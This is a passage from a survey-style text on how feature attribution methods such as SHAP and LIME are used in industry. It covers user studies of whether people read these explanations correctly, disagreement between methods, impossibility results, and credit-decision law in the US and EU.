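Once a model is running, its explanations may go to the person who acts on the prediction. The firm that worked on credit risk also used integrated gradients to show human moderators which words had made a model flag a review as malicious.

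Long lists of feature scores were often unhelpful. A data scientist in healthcare told Hong and colleagues that doctors always look at the same five things, so ranking 200 features would be no use to them. Even the top ten wouldn't help, the data scientist said, if the doctors couldn't do anything about them. Choosing what to display took several discussions with the doctors.

In banking, sales representatives were often more curious than customers about why the model had refused a loan. They wanted to grant more loans, so they looked for explanations that suggested how to turn a refusal into an approval. A counterfactual would suit them better than a Shapley value, but it might also help them find changes that get a loan approved without making the borrower more likely to repay. The interviewees don't seem to have raised this risk.

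Sometimes the explanation was the main product. A researcher in manufacturing built a model to detect faults in oil pumps. Stopping a pump costs money, so the operator has to justify it to a manager. Knowing which factor caused the fault could also help prevent the next one. Attributions can suggest which factors to investigate, but they can't establish the cause.

As an alternative to explaining predictions, the head of machine learning at an internet company and her team built models in which raising certain inputs could never lower the score. They could then guarantee, for example, that a higher grade average would never count against a student. The guarantee covers every prediction, and users can understand it without reading any attributions.

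These accounts, which come mostly from the people who built the systems, show that some organizations gave explanations to decision-makers or tried to. Neither study included observations of loan officers or doctors at work, or compared their decisions with and without explanations.

### Telling the person affected

Bhatt and colleagues found very little evidence that explanations reached the people a decision was about. Even in the credit-risk case, it is unclear whether they did. The study reports that customer-support staff could use the Shapley values to tell borrowers what share of the decision each feature accounted for, but also that the firm did not yet show these explanations to end users and only hoped to. Part of the confusion is that "end user" in the study can mean either the loan officer or the borrower. For the bank's refused applicant, whose attributions were −8 for debt and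 −5 for income, the shares would be 62 percent debt and 38 percent income. These percentages leave out the average applicant who served as the baseline, and they don't show how much less debt would have been enough for approval.

An insurer wanted to show customers how it had priced similar drivers, so it used influence functions to find the past drivers who had most affected each prediction. The calculation was too slow to use with customers, and many of the drivers it found were outliers who affected everyone's predictions, not drivers who resembled the customer. More than half of the organizations favoured influence functions for finding influential training examples, but only one had deployed them.

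Another organization hoped to use counterfactuals to help people correct errors in their applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. But in the list of deployed examples, the audience for these counterfactuals is engineers.

Interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organization. Experts often disagreed with the explanations, so some organizations had a person check each one first. Counterfactuals could be impossible to act on. Three organizations raised privacy concerns, because explanations can reveal information about the model or its training data.

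For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 design practitioners working on AI products about what users would want to ask, using a bank of typical user questions to prompt the discussion. A person refused a loan might ask why the bank said no, what would have changed the answer, and how often the model is wrong. Shapley values are meant to answer the first question and counterfactuals the second, but the third requires accuracy figures, which no attribution method supplies. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) matched questions with techniques so that a team could start from what users want to know. They demonstrated the process on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

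All the researchers on both papers worked at IBM, which sold explanation tools. A more serious limitation is that designers know users' questions only second-hand, and applicants might ask different ones. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority instead tested how different ways of explaining AI's role in credit decisions affect people's judgement, confidence and comprehension, in *Credit where credit is due* (2025). This kind of experiment can show what might work in a notice, but not what lenders send.

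The law requires some lenders to give applicants reasons for a refusal, but the interviews don't show how often those reasons come from methods such as SHAP.

### What people say matters, and what firms report using

Larger surveys from the period mostly measured whether respondents thought explanations were important. One example is a survey of chief executives by PwC, which sells advice on adopting AI. Google quoted the survey in its marketing.

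The data-science website KDnuggets polled its readers in 2018 and got more than 500 votes. According to KDnuggets' *How Important is that Machine Learning Model be Understandable?*, 37 percent said it was always important that a person could understand the model, and 48 percent said it was frequently important. The combined figure was higher in the US and Canada (88.5 percent) than in Europe (81.9 percent), even though the GDPR had taken effect that May. Readers chose whether to vote, and the poll did not ask what they did to make models understandable, such as using SHAP or choosing a short decision tree.

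For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed firms about the explainability methods they used. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75 percent used AI, and 81 percent of those used some explainability method. The most popular were feature importance, at 72 percent, and SHAP, at 64 percent. More than half of the firms used three or more methods.

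These figures count firms, so a bank that explains one model out of fifty counts the same as a bank that explains them all. Firms answering their own regulator also have a reason to present themselves as careful. Still, the popularity of SHAP fits the kinds of model in use. Boosted trees made up 32 percent of reported applications, more than any other type, and Tree SHAP explains them quickly. The survey report doesn't break the figures down by who read the explanations.

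A firm could use these methods without understanding its models. Among firms using AI or planning to, 46 percent said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because some of it came from outside suppliers, and 34 percent said they understood it completely. AI use has continued to spread, with adoption at 86 percent in the regulators' 2026 survey (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*).

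### Interviews since 2024

Explanation has become a more regular part of practitioners' work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In studies published before 2022, teams generally improvised their explanations, and many practitioners had never heard of the open-source toolkits. Since 2023, studies have described formal requirements, internal audits and wider use of toolkits, including IBM's AI Explainability 360. Practitioners also adapt SHAP and LIME to highlight the features that matter to a particular audience.

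Users still misread the tools' explanations. In a 2020 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists trusted visualisations they didn't fully understand, and Deng and colleagues cite similar findings from 2023 to 2025. Technical staff also often lack training in presenting SHAP or LIME results to managers and compliance officers.

The review compares studies of different people at different companies, so some of the change may come from who took part. About two-thirds of the studies used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. The trend towards formal practice is plausible because many studies report it, but it is based on what practitioners say they do.

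A smaller study by Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, illustrates how little has changed for people outside technical teams. They interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German, recruited through personal contacts, LinkedIn and referrals. Data scientists used SHAP and LIME for technical and legal audiences but had no standard method for end users. Ten of the 14 said it was hard to communicate with people who lacked technical knowledge. One said explaining a system often meant building something from scratch because no ready-made tool existed.

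Experts interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) knew about the criticisms of SHAP, but it remained common partly because it was open-source and easy to use.

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15, ten from industry and five from universities, between December 2023 and September 2024. All 15 used SHAP, LIME or both, mostly to explain classifiers. Eleven said their methods were not sufficient for their goals, though the sample was small and most of those contacted did not take part, so that share can't be applied to the whole field. Interviewees complained that some methods took too much memory or were too slow for live use, and that some libraries were poorly maintained. They also said the size and complexity of large language models made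 their usual methods infeasible.

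## Whether users read the explanations correctly, and whether methods agree

Interviews can show how practitioners use explanations, but not whether they read them correctly. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They asked six data scientists what usually goes wrong in their work, then built the six most common problems into a study where a model uses US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000.

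Eleven data scientists and machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company explored the data and the model. Six used InterpretML's glassbox explainable boosting machine, and five used SHAP with a LightGBM model of nearly the same accuracy.

| Problem | What participants had to notice | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | A tenth of the high earners have an age of 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
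| Old data | The model learned from 1994 records | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" mean the same thing | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns both record education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bins | Weekly hours come in four bins with arbitrary limits | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Twenty explained errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

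On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. The problem they noticed most often hardly required a chart, because the question asked directly whether the model would work on current data. Participants found the four faults planted in the data 11 times out of a possible 44. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at age 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

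Nobody worked without a tool, so the study can't show whether the charts helped participants find more faults than they would have found anyway.

### Charts with the wrong labels

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa. They were less confident than people who saw the correct charts that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready to deploy and were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model ready to some degree.

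Many based this decision on intuition or on the model's performance figures. Considering test scores is sensible, but the explanations had little influence on a choice they were supposed to inform.

People who used the glassbox model answered questions about the charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, and with less mental effort. The underlying models and the charts both differed, so the result favours one whole package over another. Some of the researchers had developed InterpretML, but the team registered its planned comparisons in advance. Participants didn't understand either tool well. Only 5.6 percent could accurately say what the score axis of a local explanation measured, and more than half didn't understand it at all. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

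### Guessing what the model will do

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two such tests. In forward simulation, people study examples and then predict the model's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict the model's output for an altered version of that input. In both tests, people made predictions first without explanations and then with them.

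The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 responses. Before seeing explanations, they were right 70.7 percent of the time on census data and 62.7 percent on film reviews. Their accuracy then changed by this many percentage points:

| Explanation | Census data | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 |
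| Prototypes | +1.7 | +3.7 |
| Steps to the decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 |

Only LIME's gain on the census data was statistically significant, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 points. Even if no method worked, a table of ten results would contain at least one this strong about one time in eight. The tests were too small to show that the other methods are useless.

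Anchors did less well here than in the 2018 experiment by their inventors, where students could decline to answer. Hase and Bansal required an answer every time, which puts narrow rules at a disadvantage. For example, the anchor for a review that began "A bittersweet film" was the word "bittersweet", which did not help users when the altered review said "teary" instead.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. This is a problem for studies that judge saliency maps by asking people which they prefer.

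Language models would be cheaper test subjects, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that they can bypass the explanations. A correct prediction from a language model is therefore weak evidence that the explanation was useful.

### Using the model's advice

People can predict a model's output well and still use its advice badly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Participants saw a model with either two or eight features, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. All versions gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments.

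People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual layout, which suggests that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

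These experiments tested glassbox models rather than post-hoc explanations, which makes the result more troubling for post-hoc methods. A linear model's visible coefficients describe it exactly, so making SHAP or LIME more faithful would not fix this problem.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either alone. They pointed out that in earlier studies, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent, and people with the AI's help 75 percent. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the explanation.

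Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews or book reviews, or answered questions from a law school admission test. For the beer reviews, accuracy was as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People shown the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| The same, with words highlighted by LIME | 88% |

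The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but adding highlights did not measurably improve it further. On the beer reviews and the admission test, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people shown the explanation were more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes there were easy to spot. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews either, so errors in LIME are unlikely to be the main reason the highlights didn't help.

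*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI predictions tended to help, but explanations brought no specific gain. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that people did better with explained AI advice than without help, but not significantly better than with the AI's output alone.

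The best evidence that attributions can help comes from tests with experts. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) compared domain experts who received only an AI's predictions with others who also received heatmaps. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them. A heatmap can direct an inspector to a possible defect, which the inspector can then check. Highlighted words in a beer review offer less, since anyone can read the whole review in seconds. This may explain why the results differ, but the studies also used different people, tasks and displays.

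Feedback may matter too, since people need to find out when the AI is wrong. The meta-analysis *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) covers ten studies that gave participants feedback during the main task. These studies contribute 98 effect sizes, but 36 come from the beer, book and admission-test experiments, so they are a narrow basis for deciding whether explanations work better with feedback.

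### When two methods disagree

Even a user who reads an explanation correctly may find that another method gives a different one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen two explanations of a loan denial, one with bankruptcy counting in favour of the denial and the other with it counting against.

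The data scientists didn't expect the scores themselves to match. They cared whether the top features, their order and their signs were the same, so Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to have the same position, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features.

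Explanations of the bank's linear formula can easily disagree. The gradient is +0.5 for income, −0.8 for debt and +2 for years in the job. For the refused applicant, integrated gradients and SHAP give these features −5, −8 and 0, using the average applicant as the baseline. The gradient's top two features (k = 2) are years and debt, while the other methods' are debt and income, so feature agreement is ½ and rank agreement is 0. Over all three features, the rank correlation is −0.5, and income changes sign.

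Neither explanation is wrong. The gradient measures how much another thousand of income would raise the model's output, while the attribution measures how much this applicant's below-average income lowered it. Some disagreement between methods therefore arises because they measure different things.

Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to tabular data, news text and photographs. They used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so LIME's instability between runs can't be the main cause of the disagreement they found. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other, as they did in the bank example.

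On news text, most pairs of explanation methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the parts being scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies compared conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 percent of the time when it was one of the options, and gradient times input 7 percent. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date (33 percent), that an explanation matched their intuition better (32 percent), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 percent). Of the 14 who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal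 rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring fidelity to the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as one check among several and presents a way to train models so that different explainers agree more. Greater agreement could make a model easier to work with, but it doesn't prove that the explanations are right. Galinkin notes that a developer can build a model to mislead explainers that rely on perturbations, such as LIME and SHAP.

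### What an attribution cannot reveal

Many users would take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that neither conclusion is reliable in general. Their result covers SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

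Suppose income is the only feature, the applicant earns 40 and the baseline is 50. Completeness then fixes the attribution as the score at 40 minus the score at 50. Four models could give these scores:

| Model | Income 38 | Income 40 | Income 42 | Income 50 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 34 | 35 | 39 | −5 |
| B | 35 | 34 | 33 | 39 | −5 |
| C | 34 | 34 | 34 | 39 | −5 |
| D | 33 | 34 | 35 | 34 | 0 |

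Earning slightly more would help the applicant under model A, hurt them under model B and make no difference under model C, yet income's attribution is −5 under all three. Under model D, income's attribution is zero, although small changes in income affect the score.

The theorem shows that this can happen at any input, with any attribution and any nearby behaviour, if the class of possible models is flexible enough. Moderately sized neural networks usually meet this condition. Someone who knows only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of doing better than guessing. Kumar and colleagues had given one example of a misleading positive attribution, and the theorem shows that such cases are not rare exceptions.

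Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values couldn't justify this conclusion, but not that the conclusion was false.

Several other inferences remain valid. Readers can correctly infer from the −5 that the applicant's score is 5 below the baseline's. If they know the model is linear, dividing −5 by the income gap of −10 gives the slope, 0.5. A plain gradient reliably describes very small changes because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

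The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show which direction to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

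This result is partly due to the rule used in the direction test, which was that a higher attribution meant raising the feature would help, regardless of whether the feature was above or below the baseline. Under that rule, the −5 for income would wrongly suggest that the bank's refused applicant should earn less, even though the model is linear. The experiment therefore fairly tests how people often read attributions, but not how much an expert could learn from them.

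Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. To find out whether an income of 42 would help, the bank can run the model with that income. Broader questions take more runs. Checking whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark could take about 20,000 runs, under the paper's assumptions about how fast the output can change.

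### Rankings that change with retraining

Even a feature ranking that is correct for one model may change when the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it orders every pair of features) at once. The researchers checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

Suppose income and credit limit carry almost the same information, and a bank trains two equally accurate models, one relying more on income and the other on credit limit. A faithful ranking of the features has to put income first for one model and credit limit first for the other, so it isn't stable across models. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features tied.

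The bank could accept the tie and report one total for both features, as Aas and colleagues suggested for dependent features. The total would be less informative about either model, but retraining alone would no longer change an applicant's explanation.

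## Why feature attribution became the usual meaning of explainability

By 2021, a company that called its model explainable usually meant that it could produce a score for each input feature. The word had a much broader meaning a few years earlier, and some researchers kept using it that way.

### How the meaning narrowed

In their 2018 survey, Guidotti and colleagues count feature importance as one of eight kinds of explanation. Of the 22 methods they list for explaining a whole model, 19 produce a decision tree or a set of rules, and only three produce feature importance. Of the seven they list for explaining single predictions, five highlight parts of an image or text, one is LIME, and only one gives a rule. The shift towards feature importance scores therefore seems to have come partly from growing interest in explaining single predictions.

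Guides for practitioners used the word more narrowly. In *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019) write that the term "means mostly post-hoc analysis". Their list of common techniques starts with Shapley values and other feature attributions but also includes surrogate models and partial dependence plots. In one example, they use Shapley values and an analysis of the errors to show that boosted trees trained on credit card data rely too heavily on a customer's latest repayment status. They call this model "explainable, but probably not trustworthy". Nobody could follow the trees by reading them, so "explainable" here means that tools such as SHAP can describe what the model does.

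Belle and Papantonis (2020) drew on advice from staff at NatWest, a British bank, for *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*. They call SHAP an industry standard, but also list six types of explanation, including text and examples, and warn that feature scores may not be a complete explanation.

Commercial products mostly treated explainability as feature attribution. Google sold feature attributions under the name Explainable AI, and six of the eight deployed explanations that Bhatt and colleagues listed were attributions. IBM was an exception, since its AI Explainability 360 library started without LIME or SHAP. These examples are better evidence of what companies built and bought than of what people understood by "explainability", but in industry the two were probably close.

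### Causes that practitioners described

The most direct testimony points to habit and defaults. Belle and Papantonis write that data scientists often don't know about other approaches, or struggle to see how they differ, and so "end up using industry standards such as SHAP". This is their impression, not a count. It is consistent with Amazon's figures, in which more than half of Clarify's early explanation jobs came from a tool that configured the explanations automatically. But suppliers also followed demand. IBM had added both LIME and SHAP to its library by 2021, presumably because users wanted them. Defaults can spread an already popular method, but they don't explain how it became popular enough to be the default.

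The Shapley axioms gave people a reason to prefer SHAP. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018), a guide for practitioners, cites Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem in support of SHAP. Participants in Krishna and colleagues' study also cited a method's theory or publication date when choosing between conflicting explanations. But the axioms can't explain why attribution in general became popular, because LIME spread without them.

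The guide also compares LIME with Tree SHAP on simulated data in which four features matter and eight are noise. For a typical case, of LIME's formula and the model it was explaining, one gave 0.30 and the other 0.47. SHAP's local accuracy rules out such a mismatch. For a case with a high prediction, LIME gave its largest contribution to a noise feature, while Tree SHAP gave that feature only a small one. The comparison covers only three predictions of one model, but it shows what a working data scientist might have noticed. The guide adds that some users dislike methods that rely on surrogate models or generated data.

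The guide calls Tree SHAP ideal for decision trees and their ensembles. Companies used so many boosted trees that a method that explained them in a fraction of a second had many potential users. That helps explain why SHAP did better than slower methods on business data, but attribution also became the usual explanation for images, where Tree SHAP doesn't help.

### Causes that are only plausible

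Attribution works on models that companies have already built. Hall and colleagues note that financial firms used neural networks to detect fraud for years before reliable explanation methods were widely available. A firm could add attributions to such a network without replacing the network. This is a good reason to choose a post-hoc method over a glassbox model, but it applies equally to anchors and counterfactuals.

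Attribution scores are also easy to process in bulk. A company can store a score in a column, sort by it, draw it as a bar, average it over all customers and set an alert for when it changes. Counterfactuals are harder to process this way, because "owe 5 thousand less" and "earn 8 thousand more" have no obvious average. Judging by how their products work, scores would have suited cloud platforms well.

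Attributions look familiar to anyone who has used linear regression, since both give one number per feature. This resemblance may have made attributions easier to accept and easier to misread as slopes.

### Reason codes for a refused loan

The resemblance is closer in US lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is decades older than SHAP, entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Lenders give these in an adverse-action notice, usually as short standard phrases called reason codes. Regulation B, which implements the Act, doesn't let lenders say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the text quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a discussion among bankers.

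The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, gives the details in its *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender must disclose the principal reasons, but disclosing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender needn't say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

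The CFPB doesn't require a particular method for choosing the reasons, but it describes two that it accepts. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. The average is taken over either all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score.

The bank's formula shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose that those who barely pass earn 48, owe 30 and have five years in the job on average. With the formula's constant of 20 included in the totals, the points are:

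| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | −24 | 10 | 26 |
| Average of all applicants | 25 | −16 | 10 | 39 |
| Average of those who barely pass | 24 | −24 | 10 | 30 |
| Gap from all applicants | −5 | −8 | 0 | −13 |
| Gap from those who barely pass | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

If the bank compares the applicant with all applicants, the reasons are debt and then income, and the gaps are exactly the SHAP values from earlier. If it compares the applicant only with those who barely pass, the only reason is income. The bank could send either notice. Choosing the comparison group is the same as choosing SHAP's baseline, and lenders had to make that choice long before anyone applied Shapley values to machine learning.

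A boosted-tree model doesn't assign points to each factor, but a bank can use Tree SHAP values instead. The bank keeps the features that lowered the score, ranks them by how much they lowered it, and translates the top few into phrases such as "amount of debt". Hall and colleagues call Shapley values a convenient way to rank features for this purpose, and *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* tentatively suggests using Tree SHAP.

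The bank would have to add up the attributions for related columns before sorting them. If it records card debt and other debt in separate columns and each gets −4, income would otherwise come first at −5, even though the two debts together lowered the applicant's score by 8 points.

SHAP can also give credit to a feature that made no difference to the case. In tree A from the fever-and-cough example, a patient with a cough but no fever scores 0, and would score 0 without the cough. SHAP still gives the cough +10, because a cough raises the expected score when it isn't known whether the patient has a fever. Hall and colleagues see this as an advantage because it could keep notices consistent across similar models, but it is harder to reconcile with the requirement to report the factors actually considered. Conditional SHAP values carry a greater risk, because they can credit a feature that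 the model doesn't use.

The 2019 guidelines are evidence that some practitioners saw attributions as a way to produce reason codes. However, two of the three researchers behind the guidelines worked at H2O.ai, which sold software with these methods built in, so they had a commercial interest in promoting that view. The law required a short list of factors, which attribution can provide, but it didn't require attribution itself. The law also can't explain why the same kind of score became standard for photographs and forum posts.

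### What US regulators ask for in 2026

In May 2022, the CFPB warned lenders not to use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported this under a headline that such algorithms "must be explainable", which treats a duty to give reasons as a duty to have an explainable model. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using AI can't pick reasons from the bureau's sample checklist if they are inaccurate.

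The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's page *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). Regulation B itself still requires lenders to give reasons. The CFPB amended it in 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* do not affect the notices that state those reasons. The largest change removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that disadvantaged a protected group even if the lender did not intend it to.

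Liput (2026) reports in a trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, that the bureau issued a new Circular 2026-03 on complex algorithms in May 2026. The number and content are so close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that Liput may have confused the two.

Bank supervisors are separately concerned with whether a bank's models are sound. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, came out five years before LIME, and financial firms cited it to Bhatt and colleagues as a reason for reviewing explanations. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7. The new text, issued jointly with two other regulators, mentions "interpretability measures" once, without naming a particular method. It lists them, along with comparisons to other models, as options that may be more practical than evaluating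 a model's theory.

The new guidance also puts less pressure on banks. It is aimed mainly at those with over $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or legal violations. One of the other two regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also rescinded its handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). By November the OCC was giving bank examiners a new framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

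### Europe's right to an explanation

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organizations to tell people about certain automated decisions, including "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people request the same information later, and none of the three articles specifies a method of explanation. Guidotti and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a right to explanation would remain a "dead letter" without technology to explain black boxes, so the GDPR clearly encouraged research on explanation. But this encouragement was not specific to feature scores, since most of the methods they surveyed for explaining whole models produced trees and rules.

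Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation, and Wachter and colleagues argued that it contained no binding one. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

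An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose, among other things, its formula and the value it had given her for each factor. The Court of Justice instead ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

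The judges suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. That is closer to a counterfactual than to an attribution. The bank would tell its applicant that owing 5 thousand less would have secured the loan, not that debt contributed −8. An attribution might still be part of an answer, but it would have to describe the real model. An attribution calculated on an imitation of the model, as in Microsoft's dashboard, could fail to do so if the imitation relied on different columns.

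The ruling matters for credit scores that lenders buy from other companies. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when they are significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, which include most systems for credit scoring of individuals. They can ask the organization that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Like the GDPR, the Act doesn't specify an explanation method. Both the Act and the 2025 ruling came too late to have caused the popularity of attribution before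 2021.

### Whether to explain a black box at all

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that lenders, courts and hospitals should use glassbox models instead. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation can't match the black box everywhere, since it could then replace the black box, and that on tables of meaningful features the black box is often no more accurate. Hall and colleagues agree that glassbox models are the prudent choice for such decisions, but reply that this is no reason to give up attributions. A bank can train a small decision tree that anyone can read, then use Shapley values to rank the reasons for each refusal. This approach answers much of Rudin's objection for loans, where an explainable boosting machine is often about as accurate as ordinary boosted trees. It helps less with photographs, for which a glassbox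 model of similar accuracy is much harder to find.

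## What mechanistic interpretability took from attribution methods

Rudin advised replacing the black box with a model people can read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability keep the black box and try to work out what its internal parts compute. They still have to find which parts matter for a given output, and many of their tools for this come from methods that score input features.

### From pixels to floppy ears

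*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Chris Olah and colleagues, was an early attempt to combine attribution methods with mechanistic interpretability. Olah and colleagues criticised saliency maps because a single pixel means little without its neighbours, and because an ordinary map covers one class at a time and leaves out the hidden layers. They therefore scored the detectors inside GoogLeNet, an image classifier. For a photograph of a Labrador, a user could see how much the network's "floppy ear" detector contributed to the classification.

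A detector's score is its activation multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the output rises with that activation. A detector with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 1.5. This is the gradient-times-input method applied to activations inside the network. Olah and colleagues thought that no attribution method was clearly right and that almost any would have served their purpose.

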